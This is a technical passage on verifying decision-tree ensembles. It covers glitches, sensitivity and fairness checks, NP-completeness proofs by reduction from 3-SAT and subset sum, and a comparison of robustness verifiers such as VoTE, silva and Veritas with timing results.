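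The table partly answers this for the diabetes models. A glitch that flips the class twice contains inputs of both classes. If all three inputs are within ε of a test input, at least one of them gets a different class from that test input, which is a robustness violation. The robust diabetes model has 23 glitches but only three unanticipated violations. If the search counted at most one glitch per test input, at least 20 of the 23 glitches were near inputs with anticipated violations. For the ordinary diabetes model, the same reasoning gives at least 12 of 15.

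Most of the robustness violations in these two models can be dismissed because the training data contain both classes nearby, and the same reason applies to most of their glitches. These glitches may still be faults, since such data do not necessarily support a double flip.

The robust webspam model has 333 unanticipated violations but no glitches, so a search for glitches alone would have reported nothing. A model can be wrong in a region where all the training points have the same label without its decision flipping back within the small range that defines a glitch, or its decision may flip only when several features change together.

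The monotonicity figures are harder to compare because the random inputs came from the whole feature space rather than from near test inputs. Every model violated monotonicity, and Chandra and colleagues do not report how many violations were justified.

### Hills and canyons that match the data

In some real relationships, the outcome rises and then falls as a feature increases. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, studied the risk of death among hospital patients. They used boosted trees to fit models that add up one curve per feature, so each curve shows how the predicted risk changes with that measurement.

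In the most recent intensive-care data, the risk associated with creatinine, a marker of kidney trouble, is highest at moderately raised levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and falls sharply at higher ones, probably because doctors use continuous renal replacement therapy, a form of dialysis, much more often above 3 mg/dL and again above 6 mg/dL. The risk associated with sodium is low in the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L and rises on either side, but it falls again above 150 mEq/L, where patients receive more water and electrolytes. This pattern appears in three datasets that together span about three decades at one hospital.

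Lengerich and colleagues' automated search looks only for hills in a risk curve, because a hill often indicates a hidden influence such as treatment, while a canyon usually marks a healthy range. The definition of a glitch doesn't distinguish hills from canyons. Adding that distinction would help only if the user knows what the model's output means, because a healthy range is a canyon in a model of the risk of death but a hill in a model of survival.

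A hill that matches the data can still lead to bad decisions. A hospital that used such a model to decide who needs care most urgently might give low priority to patients with very high sodium, whose risk is low only because doctors treat them aggressively. A comparison with training labels would classify this pattern as anticipated. Whether a glitch is a fault depends on how people use the prediction as well as on the data.

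These medical curves are fairly broad, and a high α would exclude many of them, but narrow spikes can be real too. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) gives two invented examples. Television viewing might peak between 11:30 and 13:00, when people have lunch. In a fraud model, people who leave their annual salary at the default value of 60,000 might be more likely to commit fraud. If salaries from 0 to a million are rescaled to 0–1, jumps of 1 in raw output at thresholds of 59,999.5 and 60,000.5 would give a magnitude of about a million. This could be the model's steepest glitch and also one of its most useful findings.

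Scarce data can produce similar shapes by accident, and Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise this way. Lengerich and colleagues refit their models on 100 random resamples of the data to see which features of a curve are uncertain. The same check could help identify accidental glitches. A glitch that persists across the resamples may still result from a hidden influence.

### Checking one feature at a time

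Glitches are easy to find for one input and one feature. Evaluating the model once in each interval between that feature's thresholds is enough to reveal any rise followed by a fall, or the reverse. Statisticians call a plot of these outputs an individual conditional expectation plot.

A partial dependence plot averages such curves over all the rows of a dataset. The usual method evaluates the model at a limited number of values, often evenly spaced, and can miss a narrow spike. Wettenstein and colleagues instead evaluate it at every threshold. For the transaction amount in a fraud-detection dataset, 66 threshold values recovered the exact steps of the average curve, while 100 evenly spaced values did not. On the same dataset, with 472,432 rows and 397 features, their program computed these plots for every feature of a 100-tree model in about 12 seconds. They recommend the plots for detecting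 overfitting and checking monotonicity.

But an average can hide a glitch. If the output jumps up by 2 and back down for 1% of the rows and stays constant for the others, the average moves by only 0.02. An average can also rise and fall where no glitch exists. Suppose the output rises from −1 to 1 at a grade of 8.60 for half of the applicants, and falls from 0 to −1.5 at 8.68 for the other half. The average goes from −0.5 to 0.5 and then to −0.25, although no single applicant's output both rises and falls.

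Checking every row separately avoids both errors, but it covers only the combinations of other features that occur in the dataset. It would not have found the breast cancer glitch, which involves a negative standard error. Finding a glitch anywhere in the input space, or proving that there is none, requires searching over all the other features too, a problem that Chandra and colleagues proved to be NP-complete.

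## How hard it is to rule out inconsistencies

Finding sensitive pairs and finding glitches are both NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check any proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. It is NP-complete if a computer can also translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give one for all of them.

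Nobody has found such a method, and whether one exists (the P versus NP question) was still open in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Most computer scientists believe that none exists, Basu and Sabin report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026). Even if they are right, NP-complete problems need not take exponential time. The exponential time hypothesis is that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, does take exponential time. A recent algorithm refutes this hypothesis, but Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the algorithm will never beat the methods that practical solvers already use.

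### Checking a pair and proving there is none

A sensitive pair is easy to check. In a model with 100 trees, each at most six guards deep, one input passes through at most 600 guards, so a computer can evaluate both inputs with at most 1,200 comparisons. It then confirms that the inputs agree outside F and get different classes. A glitch involves three inputs, so evaluating them takes at most 1,800 comparisons.

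Proving that no pair exists is harder because the proof has to cover every cell. Sometimes the proof is short, as when no tree tests any feature in F. But no known form of short proof works for every insensitive model, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A search that stops early without finding a pair doesn't prove that there is none.

### Turning a logical formula into trees

Researchers usually prove that a problem is hard by reduction, which means quickly translating a known hard problem into the new one. One such hard problem is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or c", and the question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

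Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, translate 3-SAT into the question of whether a tree ensemble has any input with a positive raw output. They build one tree for each clause. The tree tests the clause's three variables and gives 1 if the clause is true and −m if it is false, where m is the number of clauses. The raw output is m when all the clauses are true and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 when at least one is false. An input with a positive output therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

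Kantchelian and colleagues wanted to find the smallest change to a given input that flips its class. Their reduction proves that finding any input of the other class, however far away, is already hard in the worst case. They add that the ensembles produced by ordinary training may still be easy to search in practice.

This result does not cover sensitivity to one particular feature, which requires two inputs that differ only in that feature. Ahmad and colleagues handle this case by adding a switch variable s and a clause that is true exactly when s is true. A formula with m clauses then becomes m + 1 trees, each giving 1/(m + 1) if its clause is true and −1 if it is false. Each tree has a depth of at most 3, where depth is the largest number of guards on any path from root to leaf.

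The two clauses above give three trees. Setting a to true and b to false makes both clauses true, whatever c is. The raw output is then 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 if s is true and 1/3 + 1/3 − 1 = −1/3 if s is false. These two inputs differ only in s but get different classes, so the model is sensitive to s. If a formula has no solution, every input makes at least one of its clauses false. That clause's tree gives −1, and the other m trees together give at most m/(m + 1), so the total is negative whether s is true or false. The model therefore always predicts class 0 and has no sensitive pair.

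Deciding sensitivity is therefore NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for a single feature. It is also NP-complete, because sensitive pairs are easy to check. To show that the problem is no easier for any larger fixed number of features, Ahmad and colleagues add dummy features that never affect the output. They also prove hardness when F contains all the features. The ensemble above is enough for this case, since it always gives class 0 when s is false and can give class 1 only if the formula has a solution.

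Requiring a gap between the two outputs doesn't make the problem easier either. Multiplying every leaf value in the reduction by (m + 1) × δ makes one output at least δ and the other at most −δ, without changing how any input is classified.

### One guard per tree is enough

The reduction from 3-SAT needs trees of depth 3 because each clause has three variables. Trees of depth 2 would be enough for clauses with two variables, but that problem, 2-SAT, can be solved in polynomial time. Ahmad and colleagues therefore left open the complexity for shallower trees.

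Varshney and colleagues closed this gap with a reduction from subset sum, another NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether some of the integers in a list add up to a given target. For each integer, the reduction creates a yes/no feature and a tree with a single guard. The tree outputs the integer if the feature is "yes" and 0 if "no". The reduction also creates one more yes/no feature, the switch, whose tree outputs −target − 0.5 for "no" and −target + 0.5 for "yes".

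For the integers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, the switch contributes −11.5 or −10.5:

| Integers chosen | Sum | Raw output, switch "no" | Raw output, switch "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −11.5 | −10.5 |
| 3 | 3 | −8.5 | −7.5 |
| 5 | 5 | −6.5 | −5.5 |
| 8 | 8 | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| 3, 5 | 8 | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| 3, 8 | 11 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 5, 8 | 13 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3, 5, 8 | 16 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The switch flips the class only when 3 and 8 are chosen. In general, a flip requires a sum between target − 0.5 and target + 0.5, and the only integer in that range is the target. With a target of 12, no row would flip, so the model would be insensitive to the switch.

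Earlier work used similar reductions for local robustness. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) reduced the knapsack problem, a relative of subset sum, to a robustness question about trees with a single guard. The difficulty depends on how the distance between inputs is measured. If each feature may move by up to ε, a program can quickly find the worst value for each feature independently. If the limit applies to the total change across all features, the program has to decide which features to change, and the problem becomes NP-complete. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) reduces subset sum to a robustness question, again with one single-guard tree per integer.

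### When single-guard trees are easy

Varshney and colleagues also prove that sensitivity is easy to decide for single-guard trees if the number of features outside F is bounded. Each such tree depends on only one feature, so a program can find the lowest and highest total of the trees on F by treating each feature in F separately. Suppose these totals are −2 and 3. The model is sensitive if the remaining trees can give a sum s with s − 2 < 0 and s + 3 ≥ 0, that is, −3 ≤ s < 2. To check this, the program tries every combination of intervals for the features outside F. With three such features and 100 trees spread evenly over them, there are about 40,000 combinations.

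In a typical fairness test, however, F contains one or two features and all the others stay fixed, so the number of features outside F is large.

The difficulty also depends on the size of the leaf values. Subset sum is hard only when the integers can be very large. When they are small, a program can go through them one at a time and record every sum it can reach, without listing every choice. The same method works for the sums of single-guard trees, although Varshney and colleagues do not discuss it. If 1,000 trees have leaf values between −1 and 1, rounded to four decimals, there are only about 20 million possible sums, however many combinations of features there are. Rounding changes a sum by at most 0.05. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* adapts a similar method from the knapsack problem to check robustness quickly but approximately.

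This shortcut stops working at depth 2 because trees of that depth can encode Max-2-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false makes at least K out of m two-variable clauses true. For each clause, a depth-2 tree can give 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. If a switch adds −m − 1 when it is off and −K + 0.5 when it is on, flipping the switch changes the class exactly when at least K clauses are true. No leaf value is larger than m + 1 in size, so the hardness no longer comes from large numbers. This argument, which does not use subset sum, does not appear in the works by Ahmad, Varshney and their colleagues.

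### Glitches

For glitches, Chandra and colleagues again start from 3-SAT. They build a depth-3 tree for each clause that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. They then make two copies of each tree and add a test on a new feature r at the root of each copy, which raises the depth to 4. One copy outputs the clause's value only when r is low, the other only when r is high, and each outputs 0 otherwise.

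If N clauses are true, the raw output is N for low values of r, 0 in the middle and N again for high values. This dip is a glitch, and the two thresholds on r can be set so that its magnitude shows whether all the clauses are true. For example, with three clauses the thresholds can be −0.5 and 0.25, so the outer inputs can be barely more than 0.75 apart. If all three clauses are true, the magnitude can get arbitrarily close to 3 / 0.75 = 4. If only two are true, it stays below 2 / 0.75, or about 2.67. The ensemble therefore has a glitch with a magnitude above 3 exactly when the formula has a solution.

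In general, for m clauses, the thresholds are 1 − ε apart, with ε below 1/m, and the question is whether a glitch has a magnitude above m. No other feature can have a glitch, because each has only one threshold. Searching all the features is therefore as hard as searching r alone. (The published proof sets true variables to exactly 0.5, which its guards treat as false. Any higher value corrects this.)

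The three outputs N, 0 and N all mean class 1, so this glitch doesn't flip the decision. Chandra and colleagues' program looks only for glitches that do. Adding a constant of −0.5 to the model makes the middle output negative without changing the glitch's magnitude, so searching only for glitches that flip the decision is just as hard.

**Single-guard trees.** No published source seems to treat glitches in shallower trees, but the definition is enough to work them out. If every tree has a single guard, the raw output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature:

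c(x) = g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gp(xp)

When only feature i changes, the other terms stay the same and cancel out of the jumps. For example, c2 − c1 = gi(v2) − gi(v1). A glitch along feature i therefore occurs whatever values the other features have, so a program can ignore them. It only has to try every set of three intervals on feature i, take the smaller jump and divide it by the shortest possible distance between the outer intervals. This search takes polynomial time. A feature with 100 thresholds, for example, has 101 intervals and 166,650 such sets.

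The same cancellation makes it easy to check single-guard trees for sensitivity to one feature under Naik and colleagues' definition. That definition requires a difference in raw output rather than a change of class.

If the glitch also has to flip the class, the other features matter again, because they determine whether the outputs lie near zero. The problem can then encode subset sum. For example, we can keep the trees for 3, 5 and 8 from the table and replace the switch with a numerical feature whose trees together give −11.5, then −10.5, then −11.5 as it rises. Two trees with one guard each suffice. The output rises and falls by 1 whichever numbers are chosen, but only 3 and 8 give −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, which flips the class twice. With 5 and 8, the outputs are 1.5, 2.5 and 1.5, all in class 1. For single-guard trees, finding a steep glitch is easy, but finding one that changes the decision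 is NP-complete.

**Depth 2.** With two guards per path, even glitches in the raw output are hard to find. The trees can be arranged so that the sum S of the chosen integers counts positively for low values of r, not at all in the middle, and negatively for high values. One more tree adds 22, twice the target, for high values. The outputs are then S, 0 and 22 − S:

| Integers chosen | Outputs as r rises | Smaller jump |
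|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8, 0, 14 | 8 |
| 3, 8 | 11, 0, 11 | 11 |
| 5, 8 | 13, 0, 9 | 9 |
| 3, 5, 8 | 16, 0, 6 | 6 |

The smaller jump reaches 11 only if S is exactly 11. With thresholds 0.95 apart, the magnitude can then get close to 11 / 0.95, about 11.6, while any other sum gives less than 10 / 0.95, about 10.5. Deciding whether the magnitude can exceed 11 therefore solves the subset-sum problem. The problem is already hard for trees shallower than the depth of 4 used in the published proof.

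### Few trees or few features

For a single tree, all these questions are easy to answer. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that checks local robustness in time proportional to the size of the tree. For sensitivity, a program can compare every pair of leaves with different classes. Two such leaves contain a sensitive pair of inputs if their boxes overlap on every feature outside F. A full tree of depth 8 has 256 leaves, which form only 32,640 pairs. For glitches, the program compares sets of three leaves.

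If the number of trees and their depth are both fixed, the number of leaf combinations is bounded, and trying them all is easy. Ahmad and colleagues note this, and they correctly say that the problem stays hard if the depth is fixed and the number of trees can grow. They also say that it stays NP-hard if the number of trees is fixed and the depth can grow, but this contradicts their own statement that the problem takes polynomial time for a single tree.

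Finding a sensitive pair is not NP-hard for any fixed number of trees, unless P equals NP. If each of m trees has at most L leaves, there are at most L^m combinations of leaves. A sensitive pair consists of two combinations, so a program has to try at most L^(2m) pairs. For each pair, it checks that each combination can occur, that the two agree outside F and that their classes differ. With m fixed, the number of pairs is polynomial in L.

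The remark could still hold if the trees were stored in a compressed form. A tree of depth d can have 2^d leaves, so the running time can be exponential in the depth. But ordinary models store the trees in full, so the input is then exponentially large too. For example, a single deep tree can represent a whole 3-SAT formula, but writing it out may take exponentially many leaves, so this is not a valid reduction.

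*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) reaches similar conclusions about explaining a model's decisions. For tree ensembles, all but one of the types of explanation it studies can be computed in polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed. The exception, finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision, is NP-hard even for one tree. For the others, its hardness results suggest that the exponent of the polynomial has to grow with the number of trees.

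Such an exponent soon makes the method useless in practice. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each have up to a million leaf combinations and 10^12 pairs of combinations. A third tree of the same size raises the maximum number of pairs to 10^18.

The problems are also easy when the number of features is fixed, even with many deep trees, because the number of cells then grows polynomially with the number of thresholds. A model with two features and 500 thresholds on each has 501 × 501 = 251,001 cells, which a program can list.

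Developers can also make checking easier by restricting the model during training. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) does this so that robustness can be checked in polynomial time.

### Why counting is harder

A model is sensitive exactly when at least one cell is affected, so counting the affected cells also answers the yes-or-no question, but knowing that a model is sensitive doesn't give the count. If the target in the subset-sum example is 8, there are two solutions, 8 on its own and 3 with 5, and finding one does not reveal the other. Confirming that exactly 1,000 cells are affected requires verifying those cells and ruling out all the others.

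Complexity theory has a class for counting problems, called #P. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Counting solutions can be hard even when it is easy to find one. For example, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a 2-SAT formula has a solution, but counting its solutions is #P-hard.

Naik and colleagues count each cell once if it has at least one partner meeting their conditions. Counting sensitive pairs would give the wrong number, because a cell with five partners would be counted five times. They also report that programs that look for one solution of a logical formula routinely handle millions of variables, while programs that count all the solutions are limited to much smaller formulas. Their algorithm saves time by accepting a small, controlled error in the count.

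## Checking the surroundings of a known input

Searching for inconsistencies is much easier when one of the two inputs is known, so most early verification work on tree ensembles dealt with local robustness. A checker takes a model, an input x and a distance ε, and determines whether any input within ε of x gets a different class from x. The distance is usually the largest change in any single feature, so the inputs within ε form a box around x.

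A program can also estimate the distance from x to the nearest input of another class by repeating the check with larger and smaller values of ε. An attack program tries out changed inputs and may miss the closest flip, so it can give only an upper limit on this distance. A verifier gives either the exact distance or a lower limit within which there is guaranteed to be no flip. For a model of forest cover types, Chen and colleagues report that an attack found flips at an average distance of 0.058. The true average distance to the nearest flip was 0.028, and their verifier gave an average lower limit of 0.022.

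### Why a known input helps

A guard matters only if its threshold lies inside the box. If x has an age of 60 and ε is 5, the guard age < 40 is false for every input in the box, so the checker can ignore everything on the "true" side of that guard.

Searching only the box around the input greatly reduces the number of leaf combinations. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) point out in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* that an ensemble of 10 trees with 64 leaves each has 64^10, or about 10^18, combinations. If inputs in the box can reach only three leaves per tree, 3^10 = 59,049 combinations remain. The advantage shrinks as ε grows, and a large enough box contains every threshold.

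Suppose a loan model has two trees that test income and debt, both in thousands. An applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 20, and ε is 5, so income ranges from 45 to 55 and debt from 15 to 25.

| Leaf | Conditions | Leaf value | Reachable from the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Income < 52 | −1 | Yes |
| 1b | Income ≥ 52, debt < 30 | +1 | Yes |
| 1c | Income ≥ 52, debt ≥ 30 | −3 | No |
| 2a | Income < 49 | +0.5 | Yes |
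| 2b | Income ≥ 49, debt ≥ 10 | −1.5 | Yes |
| 2c | Income ≥ 49, debt < 10 | +3 | No |

The applicant's input reaches leaves 1a and 2b, so the raw output is −2.5 and the model rejects the loan application. The model is locally robust at this input if no input in the box has a raw output of zero or more.

### Listing the possible combinations

The most direct method is to list every combination of leaves that some input in the box can reach. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, do this with a tool called VoTE, which takes an ensemble, a box of inputs and a property to check. VoTE follows the paths of the first tree, and each guard on a path shrinks the box. At a leaf, it adds the leaf value to the output and continues into the next tree with the smaller box. If a guard leaves the box empty, VoTE abandons that combination and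 any that would extend it.

In the loan example, three of the nine combinations remain. Leaves 1a and 2a give −0.5, 1a and 2b give −2.5, and 1b and 2b give −0.5. Leaves 1b and 2a cannot occur together, because income cannot be both at least 52 and below 49. All three outputs are negative, so the model passes. If a combination had failed, VoTE would have stopped and returned that combination's box as a counterexample.

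The answer is exact if the checker rounds numbers the same way the model does. VoTE therefore uses 32-bit numbers and adds the trees' outputs in the same order as the libraries it supports.

Listing every combination takes a long time when the trees are deep. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested models that predict collisions between two vehicles from six features, using 3,000 test inputs and ε = 0.05. Checking a random forest with 25 trees of depth 20 took 2,520 seconds. When they added noisy copies of the training data, the trees grew fuller and the time rose to 53,387 seconds, or almost 15 hours.

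VoTE can also quickly calculate a rough upper bound on the output by adding up each tree's highest leaf value, and a lower bound by adding up the lowest. If the upper bound is negative, no input can have a positive output, but a positive upper bound doesn't prove that one does, because it may come from leaves that no single input can reach together.

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, a follow-up paper by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, combines the two methods. VoTE first computes rough bounds for the whole box and returns "pass", "fail" or "unsure". If the result is "unsure", it splits the box along the leaves of one tree and computes new bounds for each part, using rough values only for the remaining trees. It repeats this until every part has a definite answer. In the worst case it splits along every tree, which amounts to listing all the combinations,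 so the final answer is still exact.

For a collision forest with 25 trees of depth 15, this reduced the time from 1,637 seconds to 2. It also made it possible to check 784-pixel images of handwritten digits in which every pixel could become slightly lighter or darker. Checking a forest with 50 trees of depth 10 took about two hours, but the same method did not finish for 75 trees.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani later changed VoTE to continue after the first failure and collect all the failing regions around known inputs (*Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*). Their system flags network traffic that falls in or near these regions as a possible attempt to evade detection.

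### Pushing boxes through the trees

Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, use abstract interpretation, a standard program analysis technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. Their tool, silva, takes a forest, an input and a box around that input. For each tree, it finds the leaves that points in the box can reach and records the lowest and highest scores those leaves give to each class. It then combines these scores across the trees to get a range of possible scores for each class.

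A class cannot win if its highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score. In one example, four classes have score ranges of 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4. The third class always scores at least 5, which rules out the second and fourth, but the first might still win.

If only the original class remains, the model is robust in the box. If several remain, the result is inconclusive, because the ranges may again combine incompatible leaves. Silva then splits the box along the leaves of one tree and repeats the analysis, much as the refined version of VoTE does. Ranzato and Zanella prove that the final answer is exact if the sets can represent the guards exactly. Boxes can exactly represent guards that test a single feature, but guards that combine features need other shapes.

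When the model is not robust, silva returns a whole region of counterexamples. Ranzato and Zanella list this as an advantage over VoTE, although the 2019 VoTE paper describes the same kind of output. Ranzato and Zanella also found silva faster on the larger models that both tools could handle. For a boosted model with 100 trees of depth 10, silva checked the digit test set in 147 seconds and VoTE took 974. For a forest with 50 trees of the same depth, silva took 4,353 seconds and VoTE took 7,704. However, each tool checked its own trained models, and the shares of robust inputs differed by up to 3.6 percentage points for unclear reasons.

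### A graph of compatible leaves

Chen and colleagues turn the task into a graph problem. Each leaf that the box can reach becomes a node, and an edge connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A set of nodes that are all connected to one another is called a clique. They then check whether any clique with one leaf from each tree has leaf values whose sum gives a different class.

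This works because if every two boxes in a set overlap, some point lies in all of them. (Three circles, by contrast, can overlap in pairs without sharing a point.) Comparing leaves two at a time is therefore enough, and every clique with one leaf per tree corresponds to a real input.

The loan example has four nodes, 1a, 1b, 2a and 2b, and three edges:

| Pair | Overlap | Edge? | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
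| 1a, 2a | Income below 49 | Yes | −0.5 |
| 1a, 2b | Income from 49 to below 52 | Yes | −2.5 |
| 1b, 2b | Income of 52 or more | Yes | −0.5 |
| 1b, 2a | None | No | (1.5) |

The heaviest clique has a sum of −0.5, so the model refuses the loan everywhere in the box. Ignoring the edges and adding up the highest value from each tree gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is inconclusive.

The distance a checker can guarantee therefore depends on the method. Leaf 1b becomes reachable at ε = 2, so the rough bound proves robustness only for smaller distances. The graph proves it for distances up to 10. Beyond that, debt can fall below 10, which makes leaf 2c reachable. Together with 1a, it gives −1 + 3 = 2, so the model approves the loan.

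With many trees, searching all the cliques takes too long. Chen and colleagues instead merge the trees in small groups of, for example, two or three. They find all the cliques within each group, treat each clique as a single new leaf, and add up the highest value from each group. The sum is an upper bound, because this method rules out incompatible leaves within a group but not between groups. Merging the groups again tightens the bound, which becomes exact once a single group remains.

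The method takes a model, an input and a distance, and merges the model's trees in rounds. A user can stop it after any round and still get a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. It produces a counterexample only if it merges all the trees.

In practice, merging soon runs out of memory because the number of cliques grows exponentially. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* gives an example with ten inputs to the forest cover model. Two rounds took 0.43 seconds on average and three took 11 seconds. With four rounds, the program reached its 8 GiB memory limit after 8.5 minutes without producing a result.

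### Searching the most promising combinations first

The same paper presents Veritas, which also builds combinations one tree at a time but always extends the most promising one. It scores each partial combination by adding the leaf values chosen so far to the highest value still reachable in each remaining tree. The estimate for the remaining trees may be too high but never too low, so no completion of the combination can exceed its score.

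In the loan example, the starting score is 1.5. Veritas then tries the leaves of the first tree:

- With 1a, the best leaf still reachable in the second tree is 2a, so the score is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5.
- With 1b, only 2b is reachable, so the score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

Both scores are negative, which proves robustness without completing a single combination.

The highest score among the unfinished combinations is always an upper bound on the model's output. To get a lower bound as well, Veritas can give less weight to the second part of the score. This favours combinations with more trees settled, so the search soon completes some of them. Each completed combination corresponds to a real input, and the output for that input is a lower bound on the maximum output.

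Veritas takes a model and a set of constraints, and returns two bounds and usually a concrete input. For an applicant whom the model refuses, an upper bound below zero proves robustness, and a completed combination with a positive output disproves it. If time runs out before either happens, robustness is undecided, but both bounds are still valid. With unlimited time and memory, the bounds meet at the exact answer.

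### How fast the checkers are

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* compares Veritas and merging with an exact method by Kantchelian and colleagues. That method uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The percentages below are the average share of the exact distance to the nearest flip that each approximate method could guarantee, and the times are averages per input.

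| Dataset | MILP time (s) | Merging time (s) | Merging, share of exact distance | Veritas time (s) | Veritas, share of exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 37.3 | 2.88 | 56.9% | 0.505 | 99.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 | 0.253 | 86.8% | 6.47 | 90.8% |
| Higgs | 2,640 | 2.87 | 46.3% | 1.45 | 88.1% |
| ijcnn1 | 9.31 | 2.82 | 90.0% | 0.33 | 99.5% |
| MNIST | 30.2 | 4.26 | 83.5% | 2.21 | 85.5% |
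| Webspam | 36.2 | 1.17 | 68.5% | 1.34 | 94.7% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.66 | 0.0707 | 91.7% | 1.6 | 95.1% |

These results date from 2021, and the exact method, MILP, had already become faster by then. In 2019, Chen and colleagues reported that it took 367 seconds per input on MNIST and 68 minutes on Higgs. A newer solver later took about 30 seconds and 44 minutes on models with the same number and depth of trees. On the last dataset in the table, MILP was faster than Veritas even though the model had 1,000 trees, and the paper does not explain why.

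Stopping each MILP run once its bounds were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes of the 114-hour total runtime.

The size of a model does not reliably predict how long a check will take. For boosted models with 50 trees of depth 10 trained on MNIST, the refined version of VoTE took 23,292 seconds in its developers' tests but 5 seconds in Ranzato and Zanella's. The first model was robust on 16% of its test images and the second on 92%. A likely reason for the difference is the learning rate, which scales the contribution of each new tree. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had raised it to 0.5 in their 2019 experiments, while Ranzato and Zanella used the default.

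Running times also vary greatly between inputs. On a boosted model for diagnosing electric motors, silva took 0.82 seconds per input on average but almost 23 minutes for the slowest one.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset and growing exponentially with model size. Boosted models seemed easier to verify than random forests. The same was true of the collision models, but Ranzato and Zanella found the opposite for the motor data. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extends the restricted training mentioned earlier, which keeps checking fast, from voting forests to boosted trees.

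### More than two classes

With several classes, a checker can compare the original class with each of the others separately. This is enough for ordinary robustness, because the prediction changes exactly when some other class scores higher than the original.

Comparing classes two at a time is not enough to determine whether the model can be made to predict a particular class. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, give an example with three classes. One input gets scores of 15, 6 and 18, so the first class beats the second but loses to the third. Another gets 16, 20 and 8, so the first class beats the third but loses to the second. The first class can beat each of the others separately, but no input makes it beat both at once.

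Their extension of Veritas handles all the classes together. For each partial combination, it takes the highest reachable score for the target class and the lowest for every other class, then compares the target with its strongest rival.

On six real datasets, the separate comparisons left between 7% and 30% of these targeted questions undecided. The paper's introduction describes this as robustness checking giving incorrect results, but the experiments cover only targeted questions. The joint search was slower for boosted models. On MNIST, it took 0.84 seconds per question, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for the separate comparisons. For random forests, the joint search was sometimes faster.

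### What a test set leaves open

Developers usually run a checker on every input in a test set and report the share that passes. Even if every input passes, the checks cover very little of the input space. In the collision experiments, each box covers at most a tenth of the range of each of the six features, so at most a millionth of the input space. All 3,000 boxes together cover at most 0.3%. In the loan example, the model is robust within 10 of the applicant with a debt of 20, but its decision changes for someone with the same income if their debt falls from 10 to 9.99.

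A low pass rate is also hard to interpret, because inputs near a correct class boundary fail too. One of Ranzato and Zanella's forests for the motor data classified 99.9% of test inputs correctly but was robust to changes of 1% on only 20.3% of them. The check does not show how many of these failures are faults, which is why Chandra and colleagues compared such failures with nearby training labels.

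A prediction that passes the check can still be wrong. For 2.2% of the test images, a small forest for recognising digits predicted a wrong class that stayed the same throughout the box.

Searches that don't start from a known input can reveal other problems. The developers of Veritas used it to find the shots from outside the penalty area that a football model considered most likely to score. Some were close to the corner flags, where the data contained 11 shots, 8 of them goals. The share of goals was probably this high because the people recording the matches had labelled most kicks from the corner as passes unless they led to a goal or a save. The model may be consistently wrong in such a region, so a robustness check there could pass.

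The methods for known inputs can answer some questions about sensitivity. Chen and colleagues point out that their method works for any box, including one with unequal sides. A bank could fix a customer's other features and let age take any possible value, to check whether age alone can change the decision about that customer. But it would have to repeat the check for every customer, and the results would not cover future applicants with different features.

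To cover everyone, a checker has to let the other features take any value while keeping them equal for both inputs, and a single box cannot represent this. Veritas can search for two inputs at once, choosing leaves for each in turn and maximising the difference between their outputs. However, even searching for one unknown input can be hard. In an earlier version of *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Veritas had 30 seconds to find a model's highest output under randomly chosen constraints. On the Higgs data, the gap between its upper and lower bounds was still more than half the upper bound in almost a third of cases.

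## Finding sensitive pairs with SMT and pseudo-Boolean solvers

Researchers can search for sensitive pairs by describing the pair they want as a logical formula and giving it to a general-purpose solver, instead of writing a special search program. Any solution of the formula is a sensitive pair. If the solver proves there is no solution, the model is insensitive to the chosen features.

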